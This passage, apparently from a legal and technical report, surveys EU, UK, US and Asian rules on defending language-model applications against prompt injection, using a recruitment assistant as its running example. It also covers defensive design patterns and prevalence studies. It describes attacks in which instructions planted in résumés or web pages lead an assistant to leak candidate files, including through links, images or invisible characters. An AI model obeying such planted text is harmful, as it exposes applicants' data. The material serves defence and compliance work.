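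If the software company trained the recruitment assistant on past applications, it should treat the model as personal data unless its tests and records show that the model is anonymous. Extracting one applicant's details by ordinary means would be strong evidence that the model is not anonymous.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and hardware that manufacturers place on the EU market and that connect to a device or network. It mostly excludes services that run entirely online, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for most of the duties, though the duty to report has applied since September 2026. British companies that sell these products to EU customers must also comply.

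The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and keep the assessment up to date. Part I of the Act's Annex I lists the properties the product needs, including that it reaches the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Part II lists the processes for handling vulnerabilities, such as regular testing, quick repairs and secure updates.

Read literally, that phrase could keep every language-model product off the market. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. Prompt injection seems to fit that definition, and it may never be fully fixable. Mayoral-Vilches points out, however, that the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so the Act requires a sound process more than a flawless product. A manufacturer could argue that it had limited what an injected instruction can do and accepted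 the small remaining risk. It would have a much weaker case if it knew of a specific way to make the product leak customer files and shipped the product anyway.

Mayoral-Vilches writes about AI as a tool for attackers and leaves open whether the Act covers prompt injection. Recital 51 partly answers this for high-risk AI systems. Under the recital, the risk assessment should cover outsiders' attempts to change how a system works, including those that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. An injected instruction changes a system's behaviour in this way. A recital creates no duty of its own, but this one clearly suggests that manufacturers should include prompt injection in their assessments.

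High-risk systems can also use the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) sets three conditions:

- The product has the properties in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes meet Part II.
- The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer formally states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

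The third condition limits the value of this route, because a manufacturer still has to work out what Article 15 requires and show that it has met those requirements. The route avoids duplicate paperwork but does not lower the standard. It also does not cover accuracy and robustness, so the AI Act alone still governs unintended faults, such as hidden text in an innocent applicant's template.

The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers both that Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. However, certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical must go through its own procedure for cybersecurity. The AI Act's rules for recruitment systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act.

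The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not apply to the recruitment assistant if it runs only in a web browser, but would apply to a version with an app that recruiters install.

### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 takes effect through each member state's national law. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" against risks to the network and information systems they use. The measures must include incident handling, access control, supplier security and a way of assessing whether the measures work. Senior management must approve and oversee the measures.

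That wording applies regardless of the kind of attack. If a hospital uses a language-model application, the application is one of its information systems, and the hospital must manage the risk that an instruction will hijack it. The directive also addresses suppliers, which is useful because the hospital will rarely have built the application or the model.

Recruitment is not a listed sector, so NIS2 does not apply to most employers that use the assistant. It does apply to a hospital or an electricity company that uses the assistant, and it may apply directly to the software company if its hosted service counts as cloud computing.

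The UK has the older Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 instead of NIS2. The ICO enforces them for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. It expects the regulations to cover AI cloud services, and says an adversarial attack may be an incident under them even if it involves no personal data.

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU, and its rules on managing technology risk apply instead of those in NIS2. It requires a documented framework for managing that risk, regular testing and, under Article 10, "mechanisms to promptly detect anomalous activities". An agent suddenly sending files to an unfamiliar address is anomalous in the ordinary sense of the word. A bank might satisfy Article 10 by monitoring what its agents do, since the article does not require a detector that recognises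 injected text.

DORA also regulates contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers. The firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance, and its contracts must cover the confidentiality and integrity of data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that banking regulators in the United States and Europe are examining banks' use of AI agents, their safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruption. This scrutiny does not establish what DORA requires banks to do about prompt injection.

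A bank that uses the recruitment assistant has to include it in its risk framework and testing, and the software company will face many of DORA's requirements as terms in its contract with the bank.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

Two voluntary documents deal with attacks on AI much more specifically. The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice sets baseline measures for AI systems. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, security architect Sotiropoulos calls the code voluntary and names it as the basis for a standard from ETSI, one of the EU's recognised standards bodies. ETSI published a first version of the standard in April 2025 and adopted it as a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December.

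ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection in its introduction as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. Its numbered provisions refer instead to adversarial attacks, which the standard defines as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A résumé with a planted instruction fits that definition easily, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act covers it only on a strained reading.

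The standard places duties on developers, who create or adapt a system, and on system operators, who run it. For the recruitment assistant, the software company is the developer and the employer is a system operator.

| Subject | Wording of the standard | For the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Withstanding attacks | Both "shall ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Design for hostile résumés from the start |
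| Permissions | Both "shall ensure" that permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed" | Let it draft emails but not send them, if drafting is all it needs to do |
| Access through an API, the interface other software uses | Developers "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API"; a limit on access rates is an example | Cap the number of queries from each customer |
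| Logging | Operators "shall log system and user actions" | Record every search and draft |
| Monitoring behaviour | Operators "should analyse their logs" for anomalies and security breaches | Look for searches that no recruiter requested |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to conform, while "should" marks a recommendation. An employer could therefore log everything the assistant does, never read the logs and still conform to EN 304 223. Rate limits are also optional in a sense, because the standard requires suitable controls and a rate limit is only one possibility. The standard is weakest on noticing an attack while it happens, which is what this subject most needs.

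Some other requirements suit prompt injection well. Where developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they "shall" tell the operators, who must then tell the users. Since no developer can resolve prompt injection completely, the software company would have to warn the employer, and the employer would have to warn its recruiters. Developers must also test every system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, though using independent testers is only a recommendation. According to the ETSI standard, AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place, so the requirement to "withstand" attacks cannot sensibly mean stopping every one.

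ETSI's separate *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives scenarios and practical solutions for each provision. ETSI wrote it for the April 2025 version and describes its examples as non-exhaustive. The guide can help the software company choose a measure, but it adds no requirements because its list of verbs does not include "shall".

### How a voluntary standard can become binding

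No law obliges the software company to follow EN 304 223. The standard's "shall" provisions apply only to those who choose to conform. ETSI bars the word "must" from its standards except in direct quotations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but that deadline did not apply to companies. Conformity creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Official Journal cites the standard for that purpose.

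If the employer's contract requires the assistant to conform to EN 304 223, the employer can enforce every "shall" addressed to a developer, and a failure to limit permissions becomes a breach of contract. A public body can do the same by making conformity a condition of its tender. Under the standard itself, an organisation "shall" carry out due diligence on external providers, "should" ensure that they follow the standard too, and "should" make sure that its contracts with cloud companies support compliance.

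A contract clause that only mentions the standard would leave log analysis and independent testing as recommendations, so an employer that wants them should name those provisions and make them mandatory. The contract should also say who is responsible for each task, because the standard makes the operator responsible for logging, but in a hosted service the software company may be the only one able to record what the model did. The contract could also require a conformity assessment under ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, instead of accepting the supplier's word.

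The standard may also gain some legal weight without a contract. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that is judged partly against the state of the art, and a regulator would naturally consult a published baseline to establish what that is. In a May 2026 post, the ICO tells organisations that use AI on high-risk personal data to follow the UK code, from which the standard was developed. An employer that ignored both documents could still comply with Article 32 by other means, but after a leak it would need to explain why the assistant had access to files it did not need.

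## Duties in the United States and Asia

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. An American employer's duty to defend the recruitment assistant comes mainly from older laws on consumer protection and data security, from industry-specific rules and from government contracts. The older laws do not mention prompt injection, but several require businesses to detect attacks in general. China has a national standard that mentions injection, but it is formally voluntary. South Korea, Japan and Singapore have binding data-protection laws, but their AI rules are very general or voluntary.

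### Binding rules in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. If an employer's privacy notice promises applicants that outsiders cannot reach their files, but instructions planted in a résumé can make the assistant send those files out, the FTC could act on the false promise alone.

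A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and that no benefit outweighs it. Applicants do not choose the employer's software, so they could hardly avoid a leak. In a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can apply this test to weak cybersecurity. The FTC has also applied Section 5 to job applicants' data, in a 2010 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over records, including job applications, that stores had thrown into open dumpsters.

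Section 5 does not list security measures, so companies have to work out what is adequate from earlier cases. An employer would be in a weak position if it had never tested its assistant against prompt injection, the first item on OWASP's list. It would have a reasonable defence if it had tested the assistant and limited the assistant's permissions, but an attacker then succeeded with a new technique.

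Since March 2020, New York's SHIELD Act has required any business that holds New Yorkers' private information to keep reasonable safeguards. The law describes what a compliant security programme contains, including technical safeguards under which the business "detects, prevents and responds to attacks or system failures" and regularly tests its key controls. Private information means personal details combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number. The law may therefore not cover an ordinary résumé, but it probably covers the file of a candidate who has had a background check.

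State and city AI laws add little on this subject. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Neither law requires defences against injection, but both could affect the choice of detector, because one that wrongly flags applicants from one group more often than others might lead to a discrimination claim. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, gives companies a reason to test, since a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing has a defence against liability. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from the largest models and has almost no bearing on an application like the recruitment assistant.

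Health care and finance have stricter rules. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, applies to health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. They must protect electronic health information against "reasonably anticipated threats", analyse the risks to it and regularly review records of system activity. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' messages should include planted instructions in that analysis, because the messages come from outside the hospital. The rule does not cover employment records that the hospital holds as an employer, so it does not protect people who apply for jobs there.

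New York's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, comes closest to imposing a binding duty to detect these attacks. It applies to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. Each firm's security programme must detect cybersecurity events, and most firms must also monitor authorised users for misuse of non-public information. The drafters had human users in mind, but the monitoring duty fits a hijacked assistant fairly well, because the attacker misuses access that the firm gave the assistant.

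The department has issued letters on how to apply Part 500 to AI. The first, in October 2024, imposed no new requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024). It does advise firms that use AI products to consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract non-public information. Two more publications, in May 2026, are mostly about a different threat, attackers who use frontier AI models to find and exploit weaknesses faster. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats* reports that the department asks firms to evaluate whether their logging and alerts can keep pace.

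Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, also says that the May guidance goes beyond Part 500's minimum "in some instances" but does not identify them. A bank therefore cannot tell from the guidance which recommendations it is free to decline. Treating all of them as optional would be unwise, because the department has cited earlier letters in consent orders, which are settlements that close an enforcement case, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026).

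### Selling to the federal government

Suppliers that sell language-model products to federal agencies may take on further duties by contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause on these products that took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing rules that applies immediately. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date yet (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

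The GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or other product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. It does not apply to a model that a contractor uses only internally. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and extends to subcontractors that design, build, deploy or run a model processing government data. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also provide guidance and technical help when compliance depends on how the agency configures the model.

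Will's account of the clause includes no requirement to detect prompt injection, but two of its terms could lead a supplier to test for it. The contractor has seven days to report to the government a material change that materially weakens the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". If the software company replaced the assistant's underlying model with one that obeyed planted instructions much more often, it would arguably have to report the change, but it would notice the difference only if it had tested both models. The government may also run its own automated assessments of safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. An agency could therefore test the assistant on résumés containing planted instructions before letting it read real ones.

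A federal agency that wants a detector with known error rates should still require one in the contract, as an employer would have to under the ETSI standard.

### What NIST has published

NIST describes these attacks in more detail than any American law does, but its documents do not bind private companies. Its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, also reviews known mitigations and gives suppliers and customers a common vocabulary. For example, a contract could require a supplier to report test results for each type of attack in the taxonomy, although the taxonomy does not set a passing score.

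The Cyber AI Profile is meant to be more practical. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST released this preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Further working sessions followed in April and May, but NIST's page for the Profile still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be the first full public draft, so the text that a company claims to conform to today may change considerably.

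NIST's control overlays would be the most useful of the three for a defender. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, from which federal agencies must apply a baseline to their systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system and explains how to adapt them. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers. It says organisations will be able to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

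The overlay for language-model assistants does not exist yet. As of its 20 October update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, but neither draft is on the October page. NIST expected to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

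Even so, the outline is useful to anyone who runs a recruitment system, because one of its two examples is software that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. NIST treats this as predictive AI. An assistant that also uses a language model to read résumés and draft emails would need the overlays for generative AI and agents too, and the outline says organisations can combine overlays.

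The outline's incomplete list of controls includes several that would help against injection:

- **Least privilege** gives users, services and models only the access they need.
- **Input validation** can restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An employer cannot limit résumés to people it trusts, but it can refuse file types that its filter cannot read.
- **Output filtering** checks what leaves the system, for instance for another candidate's salary history.
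- **Prevention of exfiltration** stops data from crossing the organisation's boundary without permission.
- **System monitoring** includes automated tools that analyse activity in real time.

Each control in the finished overlay would cite the attacks in AI 100-2 that it addresses, which would make it easier to find attacks that no chosen control covers. The outline assumes that an organisation already has the ordinary controls for a system of moderate impact, including least privilege. A small software company without those controls would have to adopt them first.

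Recent name changes may make these documents harder to find. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS but left its earlier publications unaltered. NIST's control codes also use SI, for system and information integrity, so the "SI" in SI-10, the code for input validation, does not mean "Super Intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so it does not alter anyone's security duties.

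### China

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied to companies that offer such services to the public. Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures include general protections for users' inputs and records but do not mention prompt injection. The Personal Information Protection Law applies more widely, including to employers, and requires safeguards against leaks and unauthorised access.

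The detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that needs to register a public chatbot still has good reason to follow it because it supports filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

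Clause 5.3 requires continuous monitoring of model inputs to prevent "injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". It makes explicit most of what Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act leaves to interpretation. The clause refers to "model input content", which plausibly includes résumés and web pages that the application retrieves as well as what users type. Other clauses require the provider to inspect the model for backdoors and to keep the training environment separate from the live service to prevent leaks.

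The standard requires much less proof. Its appendix of reference methods tells an assessor to look for a system for monitoring inputs, a solution for detecting malicious ones, and logs or records. If the documents contain these and the provider has procedures for regular evaluation and emergencies, the service passes this part. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, so even PromptGuard, which missed nearly all the hidden text in the test by Zhang and colleagues, could satisfy the assessor if the provider documented it and kept the logs.

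The same appendix sets numerical targets for the content a model produces. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These two refusal limits work much like a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate. The drafters evidently knew how to set such limits, but they set none for prompt injection.

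Infringing someone's personal information rights is one of the 31 risks, but the bank needs only 20 questions on it, or 1% of the minimum total, so a model could answer all of them badly and still pass the test easily.

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. This covers a public chatbot that answers applicants' questions, but probably not a recruitment assistant that only an employer's own recruiters use. For the internal assistant, the duty to prevent leaks would come from the Personal Information Protection Law.

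### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest of the three countries' laws to the EU's. It counts AI used for hiring decisions as "high-impact" and requires the businesses responsible to manage risks, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records of these measures. It has no provision on prompt injection or data extraction. A separate article requires a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

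Korea's Personal Information Protection Act gives the recruitment assistant's operator a more concrete duty. Binding security standards under the act require organisations to detect and respond to attempts to leak personal data, including by analysing the network addresses from which people connect. That method works against an intruder who logs in from an unfamiliar place, but it would miss an attack through a planted résumé, because the assistant would run every search from its own account and usual address. To detect that attack, an organisation would have to examine what the assistant did with its access.

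Japan relies mostly on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and has no penalties. The binding duty is in the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which requires necessary and appropriate measures against leaks. Neither law mentions prompt injection or data extraction, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) lists direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and prompt leaking (extracting the system prompt) among the techniques testers should consider. The guide is voluntary and covers testing, so following it would not by itself give an employer a way to notice an attack on an application in use.

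Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide that covers prompt injection. The guidelines advise organisations to monitor and log a system's inputs, such as queries and prompts, and to watch its outputs for unusual behaviour. Following this advice is voluntary, but the Personal Data Protection Act requires "reasonable security arrangements" against unauthorised access and disclosure. After a leak, an organisation that had ignored the guidelines would find it harder to argue that its arrangements were reasonable, as would a British employer that had ignored the UK code.

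### The instruments compared

"Requires detection" in the table means any duty to look for attacks or misuse, whether or not the text refers to AI.

| Instrument | Names the attacks? | Requires detection? | Binding? | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | No | Not expressly | Yes | Most businesses | 1938 |
| New York SHIELD Act | No | Yes, for attacks in general | Yes | Holders of New Yorkers' private information | March 2020 |
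| HIPAA Security Rule | No | In part, through review of system activity | Yes | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | 2005 for most |
| New York Part 500 | No | Yes, for cybersecurity events | Yes | Financial firms licensed in New York | March 2017, with later amendments |
| GSA clause | Not in Will's account | Not in Will's account | Yes, by contract | Suppliers of language-model products to agencies | 19 October 2026 |
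| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | No | No | Nobody | Published 2025 |
| NIST overlays | Planned, by reference to AI 100-2 | Monitoring is among the suggested controls | No | Nobody | Final versions planned for 2027 |
| **China** | | | | | |
| Interim Measures | No | Not for these attacks | Yes | Public generative AI services | August 2023 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | No | Not expressly | Yes | Organisations that handle personal data | November 2021 |
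| GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes | Yes, by monitoring inputs | Recommended, but supports registration | Public generative AI services that follow it | 1 November 2025 |
| **South Korea** | | | | | |
| AI Basic Act | No | Incident monitoring, for the largest models | Yes | AI businesses | 22 January 2026 |
| Personal Information Protection Act and its security standards | No | Yes, for attempted leaks | Yes | Organisations that handle personal data | Act since 2011 |
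| **Japan** | | | | | |
| AI Promotion Act | No | No | Yes, without penalties | Government and businesses | September 2025 |
| Act on the Protection of Personal Information | No | Not expressly | Yes | Businesses that handle personal data | Act since 2005 |
| AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide | Yes | No, it covers testing | No | Nobody | September 2024 |
| **Singapore** | | | | | |
| Personal Data Protection Act | No | Not expressly | Yes | Private organisations | July 2014 |
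| Cyber Security Agency's guidelines and companion guide | Yes | Recommends monitoring | No | Nobody | October 2024 |

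## Mapping the application and limiting what an attack can reach

Most of these laws and standards ask for security in proportion to the risk, so a defender first has to work out what an attack on the application could do. The work has four steps:

1. List every source of text that enters the context, and who can write to it.
2. List the data that the model can read and the tools that it can call.
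3. Assume that an attacker controls the model, and write down the worst that the attacker could do with that access.
4. Remove access until the remaining harm is tolerable.

None of these steps requires guessing how an attacker will word an instruction. David C of the NCSC warns against defences that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

### The map of the recruitment assistant

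The first step gives the employer a table like this one.

| Text in the context | Who can write it | May it give instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The software company and the employer's administrators | Yes |
| Recruiter's message | Any recruiter with a login | Yes, within that recruiter's access rights |
| Résumés and cover letters | Anyone who applies | No |
| Candidate database | Recruiters, and the applicants whose résumés fill it | No |
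| Incoming email | Anyone | No |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of each tool | Only after someone has checked them |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on all of the above | No |

The candidate database belongs to the employer, but much of its text came from applicants. An instruction planted in a résumé remains after the import and may resurface months later when a recruiter searches for something else.

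For the third step, David C treats the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the application's tools. The employer can therefore ignore the model and ask what a hostile stranger would do with each tool.

| Access | Worst action | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the database | Collect every candidate's file | Limit results to the vacancy the recruiter has open |
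| Drafting email | Put a rival's salary history in a draft | Fill a fixed template from the recipient's own record |
| Sending email | Send files to a stranger | Remove the tool and let recruiters send the drafts |
| Ranking | Promote one applicant and bury the others | Let ordinary software compute the order from fixed fields |
| Links and images in replies | Carry data out inside a web address | Display replies as plain text |

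The last row is easy to miss because people rarely think of a reply as a tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot can leak data through a link the user clicks or an image the browser fetches automatically.

The employer should also consider the tools together. Searching the database is fairly harmless if the assistant can't send data outside the company, and so is sending email if it can't read anything private. An assistant that can do both can email the whole database to a stranger. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A recruitment assistant needs both the private data and the résumés, which are untrusted content, so the employer has to remove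 its external communication.

Two public catalogues help check the map for gaps. OWASP's *Input threats* lists attacks on a running system through its inputs: evasion, prompt injection, forged messages between agents, extraction of sensitive data, copying of the model, and exhaustion of resources. Each should have a row on the map or a written reason for leaving it out. For example, the tables above have no row for exhaustion, although a document could send the assistant into a long and expensive loop. The page also links each threat to controls, such as giving the model the least privilege it needs, minimising sensitive data and limiting the query rate. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute, which gives the defender time to notice.

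MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from reconnaissance to data theft. It helps to trace one attack through the whole map. At the persistence stage, for instance, the employer would ask whether a planted instruction could survive in the assistant's notes after the recruiter closes the session.

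### How common the attacks are

Several groups have counted planted instructions on the public web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the academic and independent researchers Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 known phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The search could not find instructions that used other phrases, so the true figure is higher.

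Website operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own pages. Another 18% were in material that third parties had posted on someone else's site, such as job advertisements, so even a reputable site can contain untrustworthy text. Many of the instructions were defensive. In a slightly larger sample of 15,387, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems and about 3,000 to identify bots, while about 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations.

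Google, which sells AI models and office software that are targets of these attacks, scanned the same public archive and reported the results on its security blog in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the number of pages behind that percentage. The archive also leaves out most social media.

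Security vendors have reported more alarming cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a cloud security vendor, found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a report by Forcepoint, another vendor, from the same week as Google's. These findings show that criminals are trying the technique, but not how often an ordinary assistant will encounter it.

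Planted instructions are much more common in résumés than on web pages. Zhang and colleagues used data from hireEZ, which sells recruitment software and runs the study's detectors in its own products. Of the résumés flagged for hidden text, 9.5% in one dataset and 4.3% in the other contained an instruction. That comes to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, roughly 90 times the rate on web pages. The comparison is rough because the two studies searched in different ways, but an employer can expect to receive planted instructions regularly.

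### Matching privileges to the author of the text

David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a job applicant may submit a résumé and perhaps check its status, so an assistant reading that résumé should be unable to search the database, open another candidate's file or send email.

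This limit is stricter than the one Nannini and colleagues derive from the AI Act, which says an agent must not exceed the rights of the person it works for. A recruiter, for example, may be entitled to read every file for a vacancy. If the assistant keeps the recruiter's rights while it reads a résumé containing injected instructions, the applicant in effect gains the same rights.

In practice the software has to split the job between two model calls. One reads the résumé with no tools and returns a few fields, and the other has tools and works from the recruiter's request. The rule is harder to apply when a task combines text from several authors. Comparing five candidates puts five strangers' résumés in one context, and no candidate is allowed to see another's. Applied strictly, the rule forbids the comparison unless the application first reduces each résumé to data that cannot carry an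 instruction.

### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval is one safeguard for actions that remain dangerous, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the actions the agent asks permission for. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

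Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a recruiter with real candidates. But the decline over a session would be expected in any repetitive task, and a recruiter who approves 60 routine emails in an afternoon may well stop reading them.

Users of the same agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, against 3% of single actions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them. An employer could therefore ask for approval rarely, and only for something a recruiter can judge, such as a message to an address not on the candidate's application form. The approval screen should show the recipient and the complete text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in invisible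 characters, so the software should remove those characters before showing the message.

### Marking content and training the model

Developers can also mark untrusted content to try to make the model less likely to obey instructions planted in it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. Spotlighting labels or encodes the untrusted text to show its origin, and sandwich prompting repeats the real task after that text. David C adds that even wrapping outside text in XML tags (labelled brackets) can help.

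The web study by Khodayari and colleagues offers indirect support. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing real injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injections in up to 8% of trials, but compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. An assistant that flattens every résumé into plain text may be discarding similar structural clues. Marking is easy and worth doing, but Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence a model more than its label does.

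Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the system prompt and resists commands in a document. The results vary greatly between models. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, in July 2026. With no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models and 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison reflects all of the models' training, not just instruction ranking, and Anthropic, which paid for it, competes with OpenAI. The attacks were also a fixed set optimised against an older Anthropic model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model in use.

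A buyer should still ask how often attacks succeed, because a model that yields to one attack in a thousand is far safer than one that yields to one in five. But neither marking nor training guarantees protection, so neither justifies restoring a tool that should be removed according to the map.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build an application that follows this principle.

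The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. A chatbot for applicants could use this pattern to choose between showing an application's status and linking to the withdrawal form. In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the software refuses any other calls. In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program instead of a list.

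The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Map-reduce gives each document to its own isolated model and combines the answers. Each answer must be in a form, such as a number, that is too narrow to hold an instruction. Context minimisation guards mainly against hostile users. The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query, so the message cannot affect how the model presents the results.

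One of the paper's ten case studies is a résumé-screening assistant. If a single model reads all the résumés together, an instruction planted in one can also discredit the other candidates. In a safer version, the model writes search queries and ordinary software returns the résumés that match them best. No model reads a résumé, but the software can rank résumés only by their similarity to the query. The danger returns if the employer then asks a model to summarise the top candidates, because an applicant can tailor a résumé to the job advertisement to make sure it is among them.

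Map-reduce suits the task better. An isolated model extracts fixed fields from each résumé, such as years of experience and highest degree, and software uses them to rank the candidates. For summaries, a privileged model can write a template with blanks, and quarantined models supply the values. An applicant can then falsify only their own entry. But somebody has to choose the fields in advance, and an unusual career that fits none of them may go unnoticed.

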